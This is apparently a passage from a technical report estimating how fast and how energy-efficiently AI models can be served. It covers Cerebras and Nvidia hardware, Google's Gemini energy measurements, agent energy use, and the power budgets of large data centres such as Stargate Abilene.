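Xie and colleagues expect leading models to reach about 2,000 tokens a second on the CS-3 and nearly 4,000 on the CS-4. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol is well below the lower estimate. OpenAI may be running the model with more copies or longer texts than the estimate assumes, or the estimate may be too high.

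Faster generation also speeds up a whole task by less than it speeds up generation. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras blog post, reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If generation was 14 times as fast, everything else, such as running programs and fetching files, took about 12% of the original time and would take nearly two thirds of the time with fast generation.

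### Nvidia's mix of GPUs and LPUs

Nvidia pairs LPUs with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the input, and then both kinds of chip share the decoding. In each layer, the GPUs handle attention, the part of the calculation that reads a copy's KV cache. The LPUs handle the part that uses the largest blocks of weights, including the experts. This lets the caches stay in the GPUs' much larger memory and leaves the LPUs' scarce SRAM free for weights.

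The two racks have to exchange results during every step. To avoid long waits, Nvidia divides the copies into small groups, so the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another. Alternatively, the LPUs can draft tokens for speculative decoding and the GPUs check them. Each rack then keeps its own caches, and only the drafted tokens have to pass between the racks.

A company can choose how much work to move to the LPUs. ServeTheHome reports that moving more work raises the top speed of each copy by up to five times but lowers total throughput per watt. GPUs alone are still the most efficient for slow copies.

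Nvidia also claims that Rubin GPUs and LPUs together produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. That comparison is at 400 tokens a second for each copy, according to daily.dev's summary of an Nvidia blog post. In SemiAnalysis' tests on DeepSeek-R1, the GB200 had lost more than 99% of its throughput at 275 tokens a second, so comparing the systems at 400 strongly favors the newer one.

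Nvidia wants such speeds because AI agents increasingly exchange text with other agents. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) gives a target of up to 1,500 tokens a second for these exchanges, whereas about 100 feels fast to a human reader. Nebius, a cloud company, is the first to put the LPX into service, and Groq also expects to be an early user.

Cerebras is moving in the same direction. The CS-4 can work with AMD's Helios racks or Amazon's Trainium chips, which would process the input and leave the decoding to the wafers. Xie and colleagues see a risk in all such combinations, because a company has to fix the ratio between the two kinds of hardware when it buys them, but the best ratio changes as people use the models differently. For example, reasoning models increased decoding, while agents that reuse cached text reduced prefill. GPUs can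 switch between prefill and decoding.

### Energy per token

Cerebras and Nvidia published their speeds without the total throughput and power needed to calculate the energy per token. The 40-wafer example allows a rough estimate. If the wafers draw 1 megawatt and run 256 copies at 2,000 tokens a second each, the speed Xie and colleagues expect, they would use about 2 joules per token. At the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI offers, they would use about 5 joules per token.

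SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek-R1 on a GB200 rack allow a comparison. If each GPU needs about 2.17 kilowatts, as SemiAnalysis estimates for the B200, the figures are:

| System | Tokens per second for each copy | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, large batches | 18 | 0.24 |
| GB200, small batches | 164 | 2.6 |
| Cerebras wafers | 750 | 5 |
| Cerebras wafers | 2,000 | 2 |

On these figures, wafers generating 750 or more tokens a second use roughly as much energy per token as GPUs generating 164, but 8 to 20 times as much as GPUs running slow copies. This fits OpenAI's view, as Techzine reports it, that GPUs still produce the most cost-effective tokens for general use.

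The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several. DeepSeek-R1 has less than half as many parameters as V4 Pro, and the GPU tests used texts of only about 2,000 tokens. With texts that short, the wafers could hold many more copies and use less energy per token. But 256 copies might not all run at full speed, and it's unclear whether the wafer figures include prefill or cooling.

The number of copies running at once affects energy per token even more on wafers than on GPUs. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, 19 CS-3 systems would draw 437 kilowatts at peak power. A single copy would use about 450 joules per token, and running 19 copies, one at each stage, would reduce this to 24 joules. Larger groups at each stage would reduce it further, until caches fill the memory.

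The CS-4 doubles the speed of each wafer mainly by doubling its clock speed, which takes about twice the power. A rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 5.4 to 5.9 times as much as a single CS-3. It has six times the memory bandwidth, so bandwidth per watt improves by 10% at most. Cerebras claims up to 10 times the throughput per watt, but a gain that large would have to come mostly from other changes, such as leaving prefill to other chips.

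No similar estimate is possible for the LPX, because ServeTheHome gives a decoding speed of 11,000 tokens a second per rack on Gemma 4 31B but not the rack's power draw. If 11,000 is the total for all copies of the model, a rack could run only about three copies at the record speed of 3,400 tokens a second.

Even so, OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras reportedly covers up to 750 megawatts for fast copies over three years. At 256 copies per megawatt, that would be enough for about 190,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each working with a long text.

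### What companies charge for speed

Price lists are indirect evidence of the cost of serial speed. Early in 2026, Anthropic charged six times the standard price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November, the same speedup cost twice the standard price on newer models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

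OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, also prices Fast mode at twice the standard rate, for up to 2.5 times the speed. Ultrafast mode costs six times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026) reports that Ultrafast mode makes the model up to six times as fast for software developers who use it directly, and that the model reaches 300 tokens a second in OpenAI's coding tool.

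| Service | Price per million output tokens | Price compared with standard | Speed compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | $150 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $40 | 2 times | Up to 2.5 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | $80 | 2 times | Up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | $100 | 2 times | Up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $300 | 6 times | Up to 6 times |

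If energy per token rose in line with price, a company with a fixed power supply could run one fifth as many copies in fast mode as at standard speed, and one thirty-sixth as many in Ultrafast mode. Benchmarks suggest that doubling the price plausibly reflects the cost. On the GB200 rack, raising the speed of DeepSeek-R1 from 25 to 60 tokens a second reduced throughput by a factor of 1.3, while raising it from 60 to 150 reduced throughput by a factor of 5.7. The cost of a faster mode therefore depends on how fast the standard service is.

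But some details of the prices have little to do with cost. Anthropic also doubles the price of input tokens, although Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the speed gain is mainly in output. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast mode on GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, but the energy used per token is unlikely to double when the price does.

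Customers can also pay less if they are willing to wait. OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. These discounts probably have more to do with filling idle hardware than with generating text more slowly.

### How fast near-term hardware could run

Very high speeds may not require SRAM chips. Sankaralingam, working with two of the researchers behind Nvidia's earlier limit study, calculates what well-tuned systems of 8 to 128 GPUs could do with ordinary HBM and a very fast network:

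| Model | Top speed on 8 GPUs (tokens per second) | Top speed on 128 GPUs | Total throughput on 128 GPUs at 42 tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 780 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 | 114,000 |
| Kimi K2 | Does not fit | 2,600 | 111,000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3,200 | 5,000 | 115,000 |

The theoretical limit of 5,000 tokens a second for GPT-OSS 120B is slightly higher than the speed Cerebras reports reaching with the CS-4. Current GPUs run far below such limits.

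More memory bandwidth, for example from memory stacked on the processor, could speed up the GPUs by another factor of two to three. Beyond that, synchronisation takes up most of the time. Sankaralingam concludes that reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens a second would require new algorithms as well as hardware that synchronises faster.

Running at top speed is also wasteful. In the slides, making each copy 10% slower improves efficiency about sevenfold, so a company could run nearly eight times as many copies with the same power. If each copy ran at only 42 tokens a second, the 128 GPUs could run about 2,700 copies of DeepSeek-V3.

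## The energy of a Gemini prompt at Google

Laboratory studies measure energy use on test servers under a load that the researchers choose, from a single request to a full batch. A public service also needs spare machines, and demand for it varies during the day. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used by Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, in the data centres that serve its users. In May 2025, answering the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules.

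### What Google counted

Google recorded the power draw of every machine it had assigned to a Gemini model, and how long each machine sat idle. It included the supporting models that classify prompts, route them and rank answers. It then added the data centres' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts:

| Part | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 | 58% |
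| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The host is the ordinary computer that feeds data to the AI chips. Because the host and other parts also use energy, halving the energy the chips need for the same work would cut the total by only about 30%, if nothing else changed.

The measurement leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. It also covers only text, not images or video, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) points out.

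Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, to match how most benchmarks count energy. Counting only the active AI chips lowers the result from 0.24 to 0.14 watt-hours. Including only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt lowers it further, to 0.10. With 1 megawatt of total power, a company could answer about 1,160 median prompts a second, but a planner who relied on the 0.10 figure would expect about 2,800.

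### Idle reserve

Google keeps some machines idle so that it can still answer quickly when demand jumps or machines fail. If every machine were full, new requests would have to wait for a free machine or for Google to load the model's weights onto another one. The idle machines draw power, which is part of the energy needed to keep copies of the model available. A company that only processes documents overnight could do without most of this reserve.

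A server uses more energy per query when it is partly idle, because it draws power even when it has no work. In the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) assume that a server with eight H100s draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at its peak. They also assume that demand varies between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day and averages 75%. The server then uses 220 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 271 if it were always full. It does 75% of the work with 81% of the energy, so each query takes 8% more energy. Spare servers for failures and sudden peaks add another 10%.

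Idle reserve capacity raises the number of chips needed more than it raises energy use. In this example, a quarter of the server's capacity goes unused on average, but energy per query rises by only 8%. A company that is short of chips can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as the requests OpenAI sells at a discount.

Google attributes 10% of a prompt's energy to idle machines, but uneven demand probably wastes more than that. A machine running a half-empty batch counts as active, so the energy it wastes is counted under the AI chips. Elsworth and colleagues report that these chips use 0.14 watt-hours per prompt across all data centres and 0.10 in the best ones, and link the lower figure to higher utilisation. If utilisation explains the whole difference, low utilisation wastes 0.04 watt-hours per prompt, twice as much as idle machines use. But the best data centres may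 also have newer chips or receive shorter prompts.

### A 33-fold fall in one year

Energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it started at about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues divide the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Effect on energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| Model improvements | 23 times lower |
| Better utilisation of machines | 1.4 times lower |
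| Hardware | No separate figure |
| Cleaner electricity | None, but emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by a factor of 1.4 |

The first two factors multiply to about 32, so hardware and cooling account for almost none of the fall. Elsworth and colleagues credit software, though they also list Google's own chips and efficient data centres as likely contributors.

"Model improvements" covers many changes, including mixtures of experts, lower precision, more efficient attention and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Google doesn't say how much each contributed. The efficiency gain may therefore still have come from many factors, even though better utilisation alone would have reduced energy by a factor of only 1.4.

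The two factors also depend on each other. A smaller model finishes each step sooner, so Google can run larger batches without making users wait longer, and larger batches keep the chips busier. Some of the gain from utilisation may therefore not have happened without the model changes.

The figures support the other half of the claim more clearly, because Google credits almost none of the gain to something another company could buy. However, some of the 23-fold gain may come from serving the typical prompt with a smaller model rather than from running the same model more efficiently. Google doesn't disclose which models were involved, so the 33-fold fall is a poor guide to how quickly the energy use of any particular model declines.

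Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much further improvements could reduce the energy use of models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100s. The median of 0.31 watt-hours per query would fall with any one of three improvements: to 0.16 with better hardware and data centres, 0.11 with better serving software, or 0.08 with better models. Multiplying the most optimistic estimates for the three would give a 125-fold gain, but they expect only 8- to 20-fold, because the improvements overlap and companies have to make trade-offs when they combine them.

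Lower energy per prompt has not reduced Google's total consumption. Its data centres used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). That total covers all of Google's services, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from Gemini.

### What the median leaves out

Google's published median is the average energy per prompt of one model, rather than the energy of the middle prompt. To find that model, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along that ranking until they reached half the total.

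Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts or poorly utilised models would distort an average. The median makes sense for describing a typical user's prompt, but a company deciding how many copies its power supply can run needs the average, which can be much higher. Suppose 60% of prompts went to a small model and used 0.24 watt-hours each, while 40% went to a reasoning model and used 2 watt-hours each. The median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be 0.94. If each reasoning prompt used 20 watt-hours instead, the median would still be 0.24.

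In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, the median ordinary query takes 0.31 watt-hours, but a billion ordinary queries take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 watt-hours each. The average is higher than the median because some answers are much longer and because the total also accounts for spare servers, uneven demand and networking. If 10% of the queries are long reasoning tasks, which take a median of 3.91 watt-hours, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

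Outsiders cannot repeat Google's measurement because they lack its power readings, prompt counts and mix of models. Google also doesn't say how many tokens the median prompt involves, so readers can't convert the energy per prompt into joules per token. Mytton adds in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt.

### Figures for ChatGPT

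Three other estimates for ordinary chatbot queries are close to Google's:

| Source | Watt-hours | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt | Measurement of Google's own machines |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query | Not explained |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Typical query to GPT-4o, with 500 output tokens | Calculation from the arithmetic required |
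| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median query to large open models, with a median of 300 output tokens | Simulation based on benchmarks |

OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) quotes. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI measured the figure or whether it includes the energy used by idle machines or cooling.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* calls its estimate rather pessimistic, but warns that long inputs take more energy. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed that the model uses about 100 billion parameters for each token.

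Because the figures agree, a short chatbot answer in 2025 likely took a few tenths of a watt-hour. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they cover different models, lengths of text and equipment. A well-known 2023 estimate was about ten times higher, at 3 watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batching, which that estimate left out.

Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, these queries would draw an average of 35 megawatts. OpenAI's reported agreement with Cerebras alone covers up to 750 megawatts. Most of the power that AI companies are buying must therefore be for other work, such as training, reasoning and agents, or for expected growth.

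### Agents in 2026

The 2025 figures are still the main company disclosures. In 2026, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* repeated the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025 and noted that energy per prompt may change as models and users' behaviour change. In February, Willison (2026) complained that the major AI companies still refused to fully quantify their energy use.

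The old figures are probably still about right for short questions to a free chatbot. Ostrovsky (2026) gives a figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide. This includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Agents can use far more energy per prompt than Google's median for Gemini. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median. Each prompt led to about 12 calls on average, and each call used about 50 times as much energy as a median Gemini prompt. At that rate,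 1 megawatt could handle about two such prompts a second.

The token counts come from exact logs, but the energy is an estimate because Anthropic publishes no energy figures. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent reused from its cache at each step, and only 0.4% were output. Hausfather assumed that a reused token takes 10% as much energy as a new input token because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. Other plausible assumptions and methods give estimates from 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt.

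Agent sessions also vary greatly in length. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 watt-hours for a median Claude Code session, while Hausfather's median was about 600. Most of the gap comes from the amount of text. Couch's session processed 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's about ten million, and both used roughly 60 to 70 watt-hours per million tokens. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the company Watershed, gives 50 to 500 watt-hours for an agent task with 5 to 50 model calls. Hausfather used Watershed's energy factors, so that range doesn't independently support his result.

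Outsiders can directly measure the energy agents use only on models and hardware they control. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in 2025, and Boettiger reports that the agent methods they tested used 62 to 137 times as much energy per task as a simple exchange. According to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, the GPUs spent more than half their time waiting for outside services, such as web searches, and kept drawing power while they waited. A large provider can reduce this waste by running other copies in the meantime. But it still has to keep the waiting agent's cache in memory, or move it elsewhere and reload it when the agent resumes.

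## A data centre with a fixed power supply

A data centre's power supply limits how many copies of a model it can run, and much of that power never reaches a GPU. This section uses the example of a site that can draw at most 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, which is slightly less than OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of its Stargate project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts Abilene's total power at 1.2 GW, which the magazine Works in Progress compares to the peak demand of 313,000 American homes.

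All eight of Abilene's buildings were probably running by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Their computers and networks can draw 824 megawatts and have as much computing capacity as 1.02 million H100s. The developer, Crusoe, says each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 400,000. Each GPU takes up about 3 kilowatts of the site's power, although a GB200 draws at most 1.2 kilowatts.

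### From the grid to the GPUs

Epoch AI estimates where the rest goes when a data centre runs at its peak. For each watt that the GPUs draw, their servers draw 1.53 watts. Equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, multiplies that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in converting the electricity multiply it by another 1.4. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt of GPU power. For a site with 1 GW, this gives:

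| Stage | Power left (MW) | What takes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 1,000 | |
| Computers and networks | 714 | Cooling, lighting and conversion losses |
| Servers | 627 | Switches and management machines |
| GPUs | 410 | CPUs, links and other parts of the servers |

These factors come mostly from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems, so real sites will differ.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the last stage on a server with two Blackwell GPUs and two large CPUs. While an agent worked on programming tasks, the server drew 1,406 watts. The GPUs took 785 watts, the CPUs 333 and the fans about 133, and roughly 100 were lost converting the electricity to the voltages the parts need. While the GPUs waited, the CPUs kept drawing power to run the agent's commands and test its programs. Across all the tasks, the GPUs took 55–59% of the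 server's power, compared with 65% in Epoch AI's estimate. A server with fewer CPUs per GPU would probably come closer to 65%.

In August 2026, Nvidia gave the example of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts from the grid. Facility overhead takes 20 megawatts and losses in the racks take 10. Another 10 produce nothing useful because of failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a job's progress so that it can resume after a fault). That leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. Nvidia calls this a representative power budget, not a measurement of a particular site, and it sells software meant to recover some of the loss.

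The 60% appears to include the CPUs and other parts of the racks, so it is too high as an estimate of the GPUs' share of the power. If Nvidia is right about failures, the share that GPUs use for useful work is lower than Epoch AI's 41%. But failures matter most in training, where one broken GPU can stop thousands of others. A site that only serves users would lose less to failures, though it would need to keep some idle machines in reserve, as Google does.

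Better cooling can raise the GPUs' share of the site's power. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts the ratio of site power to computer power at about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin racks accept cooling water at 45°C, and in many climates outside air can cool water to that temperature with little use of chillers. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.4, the GPUs on a 1 GW site would get about 520 megawatts instead of 410.

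A site may not be able to use the whole saving, because it has to keep enough power in reserve for the hottest days. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre where Meta runs 83,000 GB200s on 150 megawatts. Meta set aside 300 kilowatts of every 3 megawatts for cooling, but in summer the cooling sometimes needed more for short periods.

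### From gigawatts to copies

How many copies the site can run depends on how much power reaches the GPUs and how much energy each token takes:

| Power for GPUs (MW) | Joules per token | Tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.4 | 1.5 billion | 30 million |
| 600 | 2 | 300 million | 6 million |
| 410 | 0.4 | 1.0 billion | 20 million |
| 410 | 2 | 205 million | 4 million |

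The first two rows use Nvidia's 60% unadjusted, as if all of it reached GPUs. The last two use Epoch AI's breakdown and are more realistic, because the 0.4 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 235B covers only the GPUs. Qwen 3 235B is an open model, mid-sized by 2026 standards. The companies that make the leading models don't publish their energy per token. Two joules is a round number for a larger model, longer texts or faster copies, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

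A company is also unlikely to use a whole site to run copies. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If this site split its power the same way, it could run fewer than 7 million copies instead of 20 million.

The calculation also assumes that the GPUs use all the power available to them. Golden and colleagues found that GPUs draw only 50–60% of their rated power while decoding. Suppose the company installs just enough GPUs to use 410 megawatts at full power. While decoding, they would draw around 225 megawatts and run about 11 million copies instead of 20 million, leaving the rest of the power unused. The number of copies would then be limited by the number of GPUs rather than by the power supply.

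All these numbers depend on batching. In Luo and colleagues' tests of a 27-billion-parameter model, an agent that had the server to itself used 58 joules per token, counting the whole server. When the same server answered up to about 20 ordinary chat requests at once, it used 0.92 joules per token, a 63rd as much. The agent used more because no other requests shared the weights, its text kept growing, and the GPUs sat idle whenever it ran a command. If every agent on the 1 GW site had such a server to itself, 627 megawatts of servers could run only about 446,000 agents.

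### Running more chips more slowly

An operator can use the unused power by installing more GPUs and limiting how much each may draw. This often improves efficiency too, because a chip uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, give the usual approximation for a chip's dynamic power:

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

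A chip's dynamic power is proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. The frequency sets how many operations the chip does per second, so the energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage. A higher frequency needs a higher voltage because the transistors have to switch faster. If an operator lowers both by 10%, dynamic power falls by 27% but the chip does only 10% less arithmetic, so each operation takes 19% less energy.

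Real savings are smaller because static power and memory power don't fall with the clock speed. When Ma and colleagues lowered the processor's clock speed on an H200 to a fifth, the GPU's power fell by only about a third.

Lowering the processor's clock speed barely slows decoding when the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory, because the memory's speed doesn't change. Ma and colleagues ran several models of about 4 billion parameters and found that a lower clock speed saved up to 32% of the decoding energy while reducing throughput by less than 1%. For large batches with outputs of 16,000 tokens or more, the saving fell below 10% on the models with ordinary attention, because the processor spent less time waiting. With short outputs, the software in these tests also left the GPU idle more than half the time. On a busy commercial server, a lower clock speed would probably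 reduce throughput more and save less energy.

A power cap works less directly, because the GPU slows down only when it would otherwise exceed the maximum wattage the operator has set. In most of Ma and colleagues' tests, decoding drew less than 300 of the H200's 700 watts, so even a 280-watt cap changed almost nothing. But for large batches with long outputs, that cap cut throughput by up to 44%.

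Power caps do save energy when GPUs are more heavily loaded. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a 2026 review, mentions a test in which caps reduced the energy use of LLaMA-65B by 22–24% and its performance by 5–8%. But a cap that is too low can slow a model and increase its energy use. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a single copy of a model produced about 48 tokens a second whether each GPU could draw 600 watts or 400. At 300 watts, it ran at less than a third of that speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token, because the rest of the server drew power for longer.

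When a site's power supply is fixed, the main benefit of capping GPU power is that the operator can safely reserve less for each GPU. Meta's planners calculated the site's throughput as the number of GPUs that fit multiplied by the performance of each one. A lower cap makes room for more GPUs but slows each one, so throughput peaks at an intermediate cap. For GB200s, Ardestani and colleagues found this peak at 960 watts, where throughput was about 11% higher than at the 1,200-watt maximum. This result comes from simulations of training, which uses the processor more heavily than decoding does.

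Nvidia has claimed larger gains. In March 2026, it said a 500-megawatt site could fit up to 30% more GPUs in the same power by running them at their most efficient point instead of their fastest. From Meta's measurements, we can roughly estimate how much each copy would slow down. With 30% more GPUs, each would get 23% less power, or about 920 watts instead of 1,200. The GB200's memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200 but 15% lower at 800, so at 920 watts it might be about 6% lower. A copy that mostly waits for memory would then run at 47 tokens a second instead of 50, and the whole site would produce about 22% more tokens. Reading prompts would slow down more, because its speed depends on how fast the GPU does arithmetic.

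That estimate assumes that the CPUs, switches and other equipment also use 23% less power per GPU. If they didn't, the GPUs would have to drop to about 720 watts and would lose more speed. Much of Nvidia's 30% therefore probably comes from power that the operator had reserved but the racks never used.

Nvidia's August figures are consistent with this. They are for software that moves unused power from one rack to another as the work changes. In Nvidia's tests, the power reserved for a GB200 rack fell from 125 to 90 kilowatts and for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101, without any loss of throughput. The same power supply would then have room for 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks. These gains would help a company get from 11 million copies towards the 20 million in the table, but not past it, because the 20 million is calculated as if the GPUs used every watt.

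Even then, an operator can't move spare power freely. At Meta's site, electricity passes through switchboards of about 3 megawatts and then through panels of at most 197.5 kilowatts, each with its own limit. Some panels feed mostly GPU racks, while others feed a mixture of GPUs, storage and network equipment. A rack on one panel can't use spare power from another. The panel with the least spare power therefore limits all the GPUs in a large training job, because they have to keep pace with one another.

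### What money can buy

If a company needs more copies than one site can run, it can build a second site. According to Epoch AI, a site takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024. The first building opened in September 2025, half the campus was running by May 2026, and the last two buildings probably opened in November. A second identical site would double the number of copies, but each copy would use as much energy as before.

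A later site can hold better chips. Epoch AI's estimates for two other Stargate sites in Texas, in *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, show how much difference this makes:

| Site | Power for computers (MW) | H100-equivalents | Cost (billion dollars) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, November 2026 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 31.2 | 1,240 |
| Milam, planned | 857 | 2,496,000 | 32.5 | 2,910 |
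| Shackelford, planned | 1,400 | 3,623,000 | 53.0 | 2,590 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Milam would have about 2.4 times Abilene's capacity for nearly the same power and money. The company gets this gain by buying later, and could not have bought it at any price in 2024. The cost comparison is weak evidence, however, because all three sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated the cost from the power.

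The number of copies may also rise more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents, because decoding speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Newer chips are not better at everything. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, a set of 2026 benchmarks, the newer B300 processed 11% more images per joule than the B200 with one image-recognition model. With two others, the B200 processed 2.3 and 3.0 times as many images per joule as the B300. In the worst case, the B300 drew only 36% of its rated power, probably because the work came in many small pieces and the chip sat idle between them.

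Over several years, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown more through size than through efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance doubled every 9 months, their power every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and power 1.9-fold, so performance per watt grew only about 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar figure for AI chips, with efficiency rising about 40% a year. At that rate, a site could double its computing capacity every two years with the same power by replacing all its chips, though it would have to pay for new chips each time.

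A company can also buy a power plant to supply its data centre without relying on the public grid. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers. It estimates that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, enough to cover the cost of the plant in less than three weeks. At those prices, a company gains by paying twice as much for a plant, or by accepting one that is 30% less efficient, if it gets power sooner. The revenue estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' model and assumes that customers will buy everything the site can produce, but the plant would be worth building even if the estimate were several times too high.

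The company can run more copies of the model by paying for power from an inefficient plant, but it then burns more fuel for each token.

Software engineering can do more for a site with fixed power than any of the power-saving measures above. The fivefold software gain that Nvidia reported for DeepSeek V4 would add as many copies as building four more sites. But that gain was over software that engineers had only just adapted to a new model. A company that already runs a well-tuned system can't expect to repeat it, however much it spends.

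### Whether power is the limit

At the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power, according to Epoch AI, and companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the total would be near 60 GW by the end of 2026. If the new sites resembled Abilene, there would then be around 45 million H100-equivalents. These are rough extrapolations, and Ostrovsky says only that AI was using tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

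Ardestani and colleagues consider electricity the most important limit on AI, ahead of the supply of chips. The United States added only 41 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while OpenAI alone has announced plans for tens of gigawatts. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also forecasts a severe near-term shortage. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect more than half of the data centres that open in 2028 to have their own power, because the grid can't expand fast enough.

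Building a private plant avoids the wait for a grid connection but has its own delays. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for generating equipment to power AI data centres directly, but expect only about 3 GW of computers in the United States to run on such power by the end of 2026. An air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Pipelines are late, skilled workers are scarce, and manufacturers want large deposits for turbines and engines.

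To save time, Elon Musk's xAI put the power plant for its Memphis, Tennessee, data centre just across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit.

Abilene had its own power but came online more slowly than a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon began building for Anthropic at around the same time. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

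In December 2025, Ho, Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck for AI than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably also pay for the power. Abilene's figures support this. Average American electricity prices stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024. At those prices, running all 1.2 GW for a year would cost $1.6 to $2.1 billion, while the site cost about $31 billion to build and equip. Even at double those prices, the electricity would cost only $3.2 to $4.2 billion a year.

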